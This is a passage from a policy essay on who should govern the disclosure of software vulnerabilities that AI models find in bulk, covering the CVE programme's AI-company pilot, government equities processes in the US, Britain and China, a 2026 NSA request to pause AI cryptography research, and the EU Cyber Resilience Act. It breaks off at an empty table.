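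The scare started an argument over who should own the programme. Some Board members backed a new CVE Foundation, a planned separate non-profit with public and private funding, according to CPO Magazine. CISA wanted to stay in charge, arguing that privatising the programme would "dilute its value as a public good" (Andersen, *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*). This concern would be reasonable if the largest donors were companies with many vulnerabilities of their own to register. CISA was still considering other sources of funding, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA weighs ‘alternative funding sources’ to preserve cyber vulnerability-tracking project* (2025).

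In August 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, head of CISA's vulnerability response branch, said the CVE programme was financially sound. It still has no basis of its own in US law. Two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, had proposed giving it one, along with a 15-member board to set policy. CISA, the standards agency NIST and the top-level CVE authorities would have held permanent seats, and the rest would have rotated among industry, academia, researchers and foreign governments. In July, the House Rules Committee blocked a vote on the proposal. Cerkovnik saw value in legal recognition but warned that detailed rules could make the programme slow to adapt. The list of seats did not mention open-source maintainers, although they have to deal with many of the new reports.

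The number of CVE records has risen sharply. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that more than 67,000 new ones had appeared by mid-September. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted about 1,550 high and critical vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations in a single month that summer, more than three times the previous peak. GitHub had published over 7,000 identifiers by early August, which its representative Madison Ficorilli called "an alarming metric".

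A longer CVE catalogue does not necessarily mean greater danger. At the July forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security pointed out that CVE is a naming system and that more organisations now report flaws that might once have gone unrecorded. But the people who run the programme are under strain. Participants described backlogs, duplicate reports and conflicts over scope. Daniel Larson of CISA said that AI tools were finding flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that Katie Noble, a Board member who works for Intel, told a conference in August that she did not think the programme could keep up.

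CISA responded in September with a plan for a "Quality Era". Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that the plan did nothing about the growing share of records that lack a machine-readable name for the affected product. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but did not publish the results. Her complaint matters to any proposal for the programme to supervise AI companies, because it would be awkward for the programme to demand figures from Anthropic while keeping its own private.

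### European and decentralised catalogues

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, became a CNA in 2024 and a Root in November 2025. It now wants to be a top-level Root, like CISA and MITRE. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho, who leads its vulnerability services, described a future in which organisations in Europe, Japan and perhaps elsewhere oversee the CNAs near them. About a fifth of CNAs are already European. ENISA also runs the European Vulnerability Database, which uses CVE identifiers and so does not compete with the main catalogue.

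This would make the programme less dependent on the US government without giving the same flaw two identifiers. But many details are unsettled, including who would pay for the shared infrastructure if the United States stopped.

GCVE, which began in Luxembourg around the time of the funding scare, goes further by letting its numbering authorities issue identifiers under their own rules, without a central body approving each one. In August, GCVE (2026) described a draft standard for proposing corrections to CVE records. The corrections would have a separate series of identifiers linked to the originals, so readers could tell them from the official text. This could help someone whose correction a CNA ignores. But without a central body, nobody can hear an appeal, and an organisation that lost its CNA status could keep numbering flaws elsewhere. If enough suppliers and finders did that, users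 would again have to compare lists.

### What the AI companies may number

Anthropic and OpenAI are both CVE numbering authorities (CNAs). OpenAI covers its own products and services, but it excludes attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules and generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). According to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026), Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026 for software it develops, maintains or distributes.

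Neither grant covers the thousands of flaws that the two companies' models find in other people's code. The programme has given both companies temporary status as numbering authorities for these flaws in a six-month trial. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the terms.

| Company | Its own software | Flaws it finds in other people's software |
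|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CNA since July 2026 | Temporary status under the pilot |
| OpenAI | CNA | Temporary status under the pilot |
| Google | CNA through several product teams | An older partner list covers the Android team's discoveries outside other CNAs' scopes |

Google's position is less clear than that of the other two companies. The CVE Program's older list listed Google's Android team with a wider scope than most suppliers have, but that is not evidence that Big Sleep or Google DeepMind received a separate grant. Cybersecurity Dive's August report on the pilot named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

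Under the pilot, maintainers who already assign CVE identifiers for their own projects keep that power. Anthropic may not assign one to a flaw in curl, wolfSSL or the kernel, because each has its own CNA. If a project has none, the company must tell the maintainer that they can choose any CNA. Anthropic may assign the identifier itself if no other CNA has done so after 72 hours, so a maintainer who is away for three days could lose that choice.

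On its own, the 72-hour rule would also allow the company to publish a CVE record within days of its first email. Another condition presumably prevents this by requiring the company to have a documented process for coordinated disclosure and to minimize avoidable exposure before a fix. But the pilot sets no minimum wait before publication, and it would be safer to state explicitly that assigning an identifier does not permit early publication.

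Other conditions go beyond naming. The companies must have people validate their findings, and they must propose a fix where feasible unless the maintainer does not want one. They must also support "disclosure pacing", which the pilot does not define. They should not assign a CVE number to a flaw that an attacker could reach only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. The kernel's developers might have published far fewer records if they had followed that last condition.

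The pilot recommends searching widely used products, critical software, products from unresponsive suppliers and products without their own CNA. Looking where nobody else is looking makes sense, but this advice may lead the companies to the projects least able to cope with what they find. The advice would be better if it came with an obligation to help with the repairs.

The conditions apply to a company's work as a CNA, so they may not stop Anthropic from sending unreviewed reports through OSS Scanner when nobody is asking for an identifier. A formal review will decide whether to continue, change or end the pilot. If the six months began in late July or August, the review will come early in 2027, soon after Anthropic's 30-day window takes effect.

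### From naming to searching and timing

Outside the pilot, CNA rules barely cover the decisions that maintainers complain about. The programme does not require a particular disclosure policy, so a CNA can set a 30-day disclosure window, a 90-day window or none. Nor does it regulate what happens to confirmed flaws that a finder has yet to report. Even among the flaws that Anthropic has reported, only a small share have public identifiers so far.

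Naming flaws is unusually well suited to shared rules. Each flaw needs one identifier, so everyone has a reason to agree on who assigns it, and a CNA can later correct, merge or reject a mistaken record. However, several people can usefully search the same code for flaws, and publication cannot be undone, so the three protections would need to change to cover searching and publication.

A finder's scope should not give it the exclusive right to search a project for flaws. If only Anthropic had been allowed to examine wolfSSL, the rule would have kept out the Korean researchers whose discoveries overlapped with Claude's, but not criminals. A shared body could instead limit the reports that large finders send. Companies that report in bulk would register with it, and each project could cap the number of minor reports open at once from all registered finders combined. Reports of high-severity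 and critical flaws would be exempt.

A cap that covers every large finder would relieve maintainers in a way that Anthropic's promises about pacing cannot, because a pause by one company helps little while the others keep reporting. Companies would also have more reason to slow down if their competitors had to do the same. Small finders could still report as much as they liked, and a popular project might still receive too many reports.

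Maintainers would find it harder to appeal the order in which a finder reports flaws, because they cannot object to a delay they do not know about. A standard would work better. It could, for example, require the finder to report a confirmed flaw of high or critical severity within 14 days, unless the maintainer had asked it to wait. The shared body would need some way to inspect the finder's queue of unreported flaws, because otherwise only the finder would know whether it had complied.

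An appeal over a publication date has to be heard before publication. The CVE procedure often deals with records that are already public, which is tolerable when a description is wrong but doesn't help a maintainer who needs another week. If a finder refuses an extension, a small panel could hear both sides and decide within 72 hours, with publication on hold until then. It could grant up to 14 days, or none if attackers are already using the flaw. Distributors such as Debian should also be able to argue for earlier publication, because users may need a warning more than the maintainer needs time.

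Under such a procedure, Microsoft would probably have got the two extra days it wanted in January 2015. But a finder sending thousands of reports could produce hundreds of appeals, so the panel would need paid staff and the power to dismiss weak ones quickly.

Removal would be the weakest of the three. An AI company that lost its CNA status could still search for flaws, report them and publish them, while other CNAs assigned the identifiers. To make membership worth keeping, projects could give members an agreed contact, and large buyers of AI services could ask whether a company belonged. Maintainers could also put minor bulk reports from non-members at the back of the queue, but they should not delay serious reports, because users would suffer for the finder's misconduct.

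### Who could run it

The CVE Program is the obvious candidate to set shared rules, since it already has the two companies in a pilot and has a review ahead. It has been working on the wider problem since at least May 2025, when its minutes record draft rules on scope and mediation for researcher CNAs (CVE Program, 2025). The review could set a number for "disclosure pacing" and require members to record their deadline extensions.

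Asking the programme to judge every argument over timing would be riskier, because it is already struggling with its own work, and its neutrality on disclosure policy makes it easier for organisations with very different policies to belong. Cerkovnik has said that the pilot may require people with AI expertise in the programme's leadership. Many of the best-qualified people work for the companies under review, so they should not vote on their employers' cases. Maintainers should have seats too.

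CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has more experience of timing disputes and has dealt with finders and vendors for decades, but it also relies on US government money. ENISA could offer a second panel with separate funding, although a Californian company would have to agree to accept its decisions. Akrites, the shared response team for open source, may be closest to the maintainers, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped launch it, so it would be judging its own backers.

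Another possibility is Gold Eagle, the US government's new clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that some experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could be of some use in helping organisations decide what to patch first. Setting patching priorities is a different job from ruling on a maintainer's request for more time.

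The most practical arrangement is probably for the CVE Board to write the common conditions and for CERT/CC or ENISA to hear appeals about timing. To cover the cost of appeals, large finders should pay into a fund they do not control, in proportion to the number of reports they send. The appeal panels would need to see the details of unfixed flaws only when somebody appealed, and should not keep them afterwards, since criminals and intelligence agencies would want a store of such details.

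## The case for government judgement, and the precedent of vulnerability equities processes

A panel at CERT/CC could judge whether a maintainer needs another fortnight to fix a flaw, but it would not know whether a foreign intelligence service was already using the flaw, or whether an allied one was using it to watch a terrorist cell. A government might know both. Its officials can also ask the people who protect power grids and military networks how much damage an attack would do. Anthropic's managers have only some of this information, and voters cannot dismiss them. Supporters of government judgement conclude that decisions about flaws affecting national security belong to government officials, who can weigh intelligence, defence and public safety together and who answer to an elected president or parliament.

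The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, arguing that officials may need to keep some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Joyce called weighing the risks and benefits "a vital responsibility of the Federal Government".

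### How the US process works

In a vulnerabilities equities process, a government weighs its agencies' stakes in a flaw, which officials call "equities", and decides whether to disclose the flaw or keep it for its own use. The United States has had such a process since 2010, but few outsiders paid attention to it until Heartbleed. In April 2014 Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's classified networks, had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this, as the privacy and security expert Soghoian recounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026).

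Two years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking the NSA's attack tools. In November 2017 the White House published a charter, which Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes as a response to the demands for openness that followed the leaks. The charter is government policy rather than law, so a president can change it.

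The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing a flaw the default unless the government can show an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. This charter requires a flaw to go through the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, even if nobody else is. It excludes badly configured devices and products that were designed without security features.

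The agency that knows of the flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat alerts the other agencies within one working day, and any agency with a stake has five working days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies' experts have seven working days to reach agreement before the matter goes to the Equities Review Board.

The board meets monthly. Its members come from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the Central Intelligence Agency, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and the FBI through Justice. The charter lists four groups of questions for them to consider.

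| Considerations | What the board asks, in brief |
|---|---|
| Defence | How widely do people use the product? How likely are attackers to learn of the flaw, and how much harm could they do? Would the vendor patch it, and would users install the patch? |
| Intelligence, law enforcement and operations | How useful is the flaw against important targets? Could the agency get the same result another way? Would disclosure reveal its sources or methods? |
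| Commerce | How would industry react if it learned that the government had known? |
| International partnerships | How would other countries react? |

The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it cannot. An agency that loses the vote can contest the result through the National Security Council, where the dispute can go as high as the president. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency should normally tell the vendor within seven working days. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year until the flaw becomes public or someone fixes it.

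The board also has options between telling the vendor and telling nobody. It can publish advice on protecting a system without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in secret, or inform the vendor indirectly.

The exemptions are the weakest part of the charter. A flaw can bypass the board's review if it is connected with certain sensitive operations, or if an agency learned of it under a non-disclosure agreement with a company or a foreign government and so may not be free to disclose it. The agency keeps its own list of these flaws and reports to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are. A classified annex defines the exempt categories. Flaws found through security research or the response to an attack are also exempt if the agency intends to disclose them quickly, which is reasonable because a board meeting would only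 delay disclosure.

### What the government reports

US law requires ODNI to send Congress's intelligence committees a classified report each year. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the report must cover how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they withheld from review and how many the government disclosed. The public gets only a short appendix to the report.

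The latest published figures are in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. ODNI could not say how many of the 39 flaws the vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

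The 10 reconsidered flaws show that the yearly review does lead to some disclosures. But the government had withheld these flaws, about a quarter of those disclosed, since at least the previous year, and vendors could do nothing about them in the meantime. ODNI does not publish the number of flaws kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share the government discloses.

The NSA's stockpile of unknown flaws may be smaller than many people imagine. At the Defcon hacker conference in 2016, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, used interviews, public documents and budgets to estimate that it held dozens. Most of his audience had guessed hundreds, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). The estimate is ten years old and predates AI systems that find flaws by the thousand. Even a small stockpile can do a great deal of damage, as the NSA learned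 in 2017.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough that they should tell Microsoft. The NSA told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

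On 12 May, attackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. In June, NotPetya, which used EternalBlue among other methods, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at more than $10 billion.

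The NSA's defenders can point out that Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before WannaCry struck, and that computers with the patch were safe from EternalBlue. They can therefore blame the disaster mainly on slow patching, and they are partly right. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, users would have had years rather than weeks to install the fix, and many of the computers still exposed in May 2017 would have been updated or thrown away.

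The charter came out six months after WannaCry, and The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to growing concern about such losses. One of the charter's questions, how likely attackers are to learn of a flaw, is broad enough to include theft. But an agency that wants to keep a flaw is unlikely to tell the board that its own security is poor. No public record shows whether the board ever considered the flaw behind EternalBlue.

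AI companies face the same danger. In November Anthropic had thousands of confirmed findings that it had not yet reported, and a thief would want them for the same reason the Shadow Brokers' customers wanted the NSA's tools.

### Britain and China

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its equities process in November 2018. Like the American charter, it starts from a presumption of disclosure. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw and refers any it cannot agree on to a board. The board's chair usually comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks, and the NCSC's chief executive makes the final decision in difficult cases. In exceptional cases, the chief executive can refer the matter to the director of GCHQ and then to the foreign secretary. At least once a year,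 the board reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret.

This gives defenders more power than they have in Washington, although they still work for an agency that spies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who is independent of the agencies, also examines how the process works. The British exemptions include flaws that an allied government has already considered and shared with Britain, and flaws in products that the vendor no longer supports. The second exemption makes sense for old commercial programs, which no one can patch, but less so for abandoned open-source software, which anyone is free to repair.

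China's rules cover vulnerabilities found by companies as well as those found by the state. Since 1 September 2021, companies that make or supply network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council that the ministry shares these vulnerability reports with other bodies, and that some reach the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

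In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging library that a huge number of programs use. Following the practice of coordinated disclosure, the engineer privately told the volunteers who maintain it at the Apache Software Foundation. China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government too. The suspension gives any Chinese company that finds a flaw in a foreign project good reason to tell the state at once.

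| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which flaws reach the state's process | Those that agencies discover or obtain | Those that GCHQ and its partners discover or obtain | Those that companies must report in their own products, among others |
| Who decides | A board of ten government bodies | Technical panel, then a board usually chaired from the NCSC | The ministry receives the reports; no published procedure covers the intelligence service's use of them |
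| Stated starting point | Disclosure | Disclosure | Report to the state within 48 hours |
| Last resort in a dispute | The president | The foreign secretary | None published |
| Review from outside the agencies | Congressional intelligence committees, in secret | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | None published |

Defenders of the Chinese rule can fairly say that a government that hears about flaws early can protect its ministries and hospitals early. But it can also use that knowledge to attack hospitals in other countries, and nobody outside can tell which it is doing. The American and British processes at least require somebody to argue for the people exposed to the flaws.

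### When Google decided alone

Governments do not always get to make the choice. In early 2021 Google's Project Zero described a group of highly skilled hackers who had used 11 previously unknown flaws over about nine months to break into iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. The hackers planted their attacks on websites they expected their targets to visit. Google reported the flaws, the vendors fixed them, and Project Zero published its analysis.

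In March 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that the hackers worked for a Western government and that Google's actions had ended an active counter-terrorism operation. Some Google employees thought the company should leave such operations alone, while others thought it was entitled to protect its users. MIT Technology Review could not establish whether Google had warned any government beforehand. Google replied that Project Zero works on finding and fixing flaws and does not try to identify who is using them.

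This case is the best example for supporters of government judgement. If the report is right, Google's actions may have put people in more danger, and no official had a chance to argue for a delay. A private security team made a decision that would have gone to ten government bodies in Washington.

But Google had decent reasons. Anyone who visited the websites could have been attacked, and other hackers could have found the same flaws. The company also had no reliable way to tell a justified operation from an abusive one. Spies hide their identity, and a government tracking journalists would call them terrorists if Google asked. If Google had made an exception for one Western government, it would have had to decide which other governments deserved one. A rule that ignores the attacker's identity avoids that decision and suits a company with customers in nearly every country.

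### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In 2026 US officials stepped in much earlier. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, unlike the coding mistake in wolfSSL's certificate check, so no single maintainer could patch them. Everyone who used the affected methods would eventually have to switch to others.

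On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It also told them to remove several unapproved kinds of encryption, including some that websites commonly use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

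The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story citing two anonymous sources, adds that Google also paused. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, 2026).

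The NSA was also considering permanent rules. Reuters' sources said these might require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial customers could do with the models, and give the NSA a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause, and they defended the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders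 time to act.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a podcast broadcast the next day. He said the government had correctly claimed the decision about "who sees what when", but called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it was so strong. This falls well short of saying that officials should decide when Anthropic tells curl about a memory error.

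The joint statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, and accepts that a dangerous discovery may have to stay private while people assess it and prepare defences. But Goldwasser distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried in public to break it and failed, and nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

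The events of the autumn support her distinction. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests a third could do the same. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. A general lag in capability is a poor guide to who will break a particular cipher first, but a pause that uses up two-thirds of that lead is hard to call safe. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

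The government's position also has some merit. A company that published a practical attack on common encryption would expose banks, hospitals and private messages at once, and replacing the affected methods takes years. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work, which is plausible after EternalBlue. The early reports also led to a public warning within months, sooner than the companies expected, according to VandeHei, who considers the NSA's approach "smart, proactive thinking". Telling everyone to change their encryption suggests that the government did not want only to exploit the weaknesses.

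Officials did not name the affected methods in the warning, and neither did NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, in its short statement on 3 December. The price of bitcoin fell sharply. Filippo Valsorda maintains the Go programming language's open-source cryptography library, which many programs rely on for their encryption. He would have to replace the weak methods, but he had to guess what they were. He studied which methods the NSA had told its own users to drop and inferred that the secret might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves.

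### Would a company's flaws enter the process?

The NSA's request seems to have had little to do with the equities process. The board decides whether to disclose flaws the government knows about, and has no stated power to stop a private company from looking for more. Soghoian thinks the process probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If so, officials handled the most important private discoveries of the year without the safeguards the charter provides for an ordinary Windows bug.

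Software flaws would seldom enter the process either. The charter defines a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, so wolfSSL's certificate flaw counted as publicly known as soon as Anthropic told the company about it. If an intelligence agency had heard about the flaw the next day, the agency would have had no duty to submit it to the board, even though almost nobody else knew about it.

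If Anthropic had gone to the government first, the charter would in principle have applied, because an agency would have obtained a new flaw that the vendor did not know about. But the agency could have avoided a review by receiving the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement. Whether ten government bodies discuss a flaw can therefore depend on whether the finder tells the vendor or the government first, and on whether a non-disclosure agreement covers what it tells the government.

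The published charter has a worse loophole after disclosure to the vendor. It covers whether to tell the vendor about a flaw, but contains no general ban on using the flaw once the vendor knows about it. The flaw remains useful to an attacker throughout the patch gap, so an agency that received Anthropic's reports on the same day as the maintainers could break into unpatched systems for weeks without asking the board.

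Supporters could ask the White House to close these gaps by extending the charter to every serious flaw that a large private finder reports. The board could not handle that volume. It released 39 flaws in all of fiscal 2023, whereas Anthropic alone had reported about 530 serious ones by May 2026. Michael Daniel, who held Joyce's post under Barack Obama and knows the process first-hand, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI-driven discovery requires changes to it even for the flaws that the government wants to keep secret.

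A larger staff would still leave some of the people affected unrepresented. The Commerce Department can represent American industry, and Homeland Security the networks it helps to protect, but nobody on the board represents a volunteer maintainer in Germany or a hospital in Kenya that uses the volunteer's library. The process does badly under Grant and Keohane's participation model, in which power-holders answer to the people their decisions affect. It does better under their delegation model, since the board's members answer to a president whom Americans elected and to committees that can at least see the classified figures.

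The members also have a conflict of interest that private finders mostly lack. Google may gain when a flaw embarrasses Apple, as Schneier complained, but it does not need the flaw to stay open, as the NSA sometimes does. For Soghoian, the question "underneath all of this" is whether the NSA already knew about this year's cryptographic weaknesses. No evidence suggests that it did, but nobody without a clearance can check.

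Parts of the charter would transfer well to Anthropic. When it extends a deadline, Anthropic should ask the charter's questions about how widely people use a product, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether users will install a patch. It could publish a similar list and record its answers. It could also copy the rule that someone must reconsider every flaw that stays secret, though a year is far too long to wait when models can rediscover a flaw in days. It would be more sensible for Anthropic to review its confirmed but unreported findings every month.

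### What early notice would risk

If the government had early notice of a flaw, CISA could check whether federal agencies and power companies use the affected software, and an intelligence agency might recognise the flaw from an attack it was already investigating. But each additional recipient increases the risk that the details will be stolen. EternalBlue leaked from the NSA, even though secrecy is central to that agency's work. A single store of unfixed flaws reported by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would be one of the most valuable targets in the world.

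Other governments would want the same early notice. If Anthropic gives the US government two weeks' notice of flaws in the Linux kernel, it will struggle to explain to the German or Indian government why it should wait. China already demands early reports from companies operating there, and a similar American rule would make that demand harder to criticise. Once twenty governments had the details of a flaw, it would hardly be secret, and several of them would probably be exploiting it.

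Maintainers might also stop co-operating. Many of them live outside the United States, and some would object to confirming a flaw for a company that had already described it to the NSA. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptographic community regards the agency as malicious. A maintainer who expects a report to help American spies has a reason to publish it immediately. The maintainer of libxml2 decided to publish reports immediately for other reasons.

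Withholding reports from the NSA would give only limited protection. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and has sometimes slowed their release. If it can run the same models on the same code, it can find many of the same flaws without any report, and those discoveries do fall under the charter. This makes it more important for the finder to tell the maintainer quickly, because the maintainer can then start the repair whatever the agency decides.

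The case for government judgement rests largely on officials knowing things that companies don't, which is a good reason for officials to share what they know. If an agency learns that attackers are using a flaw Anthropic has reported, it can tell Anthropic and the maintainer, and Anthropic's policy then cuts the disclosure window to seven days. The agency doesn't need to see the rest of Anthropic's queue to do this, since CISA already publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use.

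Private finders should notify a defensive agency such as CISA only about flaws that threaten essential services, and no earlier than they notify the maintainer. The government should promise in writing that no agency will use the flaw before users have had a reasonable time to install the fix. Following Britain's arrangement, a judge with a security clearance could check that agencies keep this promise, since the judge can read the files without publishing them.

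Weaknesses in cryptography need a separate rule, because there may be no maintainer to tell and no quick fix. An official who wants a company to keep such a finding private should have to ask in writing, give an end date and inform the intelligence committees of Congress. Maintainers of the main encryption libraries should learn which methods to replace before the public warning goes out, even if they don't learn how the attack works.

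## The case for legal duties on companies that find flaws

A government can hold private finders to account without making their decisions for them. An electricity company chooses which cable to repair first, but the law sets safety standards, requires the company to report serious accidents and lets injured people claim compensation. Companies that search open-source software in bulk could face similar rules. Anthropic would still choose which library to scan and how to write each report. The law would set a few minimum obligations, such as a time limit for telling the maintainer about a confirmed flaw, and give somebody the power to enforce them.

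The case for legal duties gets stronger as more people depend on the service. A student who finds one bug a year doesn't need to be regulated, but when hundreds of projects learn about their flaws from the same company, delays there expose people who have never dealt with it. Their protection now depends largely on policies that the company can change at will, whereas it could not change a legal duty. Courts and regulators can also hear from people who would struggle to get press attention, such as the owner of a clinic whose records criminals have encrypted.

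### The European rules

The closest thing to such a law is the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. These duties apply to manufacturers, the people or companies that market a product under their own name.

A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's official summary, *Cyber Resilience Act*, a final report must follow within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to the EU agency ENISA through a shared platform. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*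 that the platform was running by mid-September. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and if it is too slow, the national team can tell them instead. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duties start only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used the flaw, and the Act's preamble exempts flaws found through good-faith research. They would therefore not have applied to wolfSSL's certificate flaw unless someone had used it in an attack. A manufacturer can also avoid the duty to report by not learning of an attack. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's guide, explains that the Act does not oblige companies to search their old products. If they do learn of an attack, they have to report it even for a product they no longer support.

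Almost none of this applies to volunteers. The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are legal persons (often foundations) that give a project sustained support and keep it viable. A steward must write a security policy, co-operate with regulators and report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop, but regulators cannot fine it. Under the Act's timetable, stewards' duties begin in December 2027. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* includes them only "once applicable", though its *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists them beside manufacturers, as if they already had to report.

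In July 2026 the Commission published non-binding guidance on who falls into which category. According to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), people who contribute code without controlling releases are not responsible for the software, and a donation link or a separate offer of paid support does not turn a free project into a commercial product. curl, which is not a legal entity, therefore seems to have neither a manufacturer nor a steward. wolfSSL sells licences, so for EU customers it would be the manufacturer of the paid version and have a steward's duties for the free one.

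Another provision, which also starts in December 2027, comes close to what FFmpeg's developers demanded. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product must report it to the component's maintainers and address the flaw in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share the code. If Google found a flaw in 2028 in a part of FFmpeg that it ships with Chrome, it would have to protect Chrome's users, and if it wrote a fix, it could no longer send FFmpeg's volunteers only a report. But Google could instead remove the faulty part from Chrome, and then it would have little code to share that FFmpeg could use. The provision also does not require Google to pay anyone.

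Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes how the Commission's guidance limits this duty. The manufacturer should use the maintainer's own reporting channel. It need not report a flaw if the component has no maintainer, or if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows. The exception for known flaws should reduce duplicate reports, but it will work badly while a maintainer is keeping a flaw secret. If fifty device makers find the same flaw in wolfSSL's software, each may have to write to wolfSSL because none can confirm that the company already knows.

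### When an AI company is covered

The Act has no category for companies that find flaws in other people's products, so an AI company's duties depend on what it supplies to users. The Act covers software that people install, such as Claude's phone app, but usually not services they reach through a browser, so the Claude website on its own is probably not covered. The servers behind an app can count as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software on them and the app cannot work without that software. Orrick notes that a manufacturer's internal systems, such as the software its staff use, do not count.

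| What happens | The AI company's duty under the Act | From |
|---|---|---|
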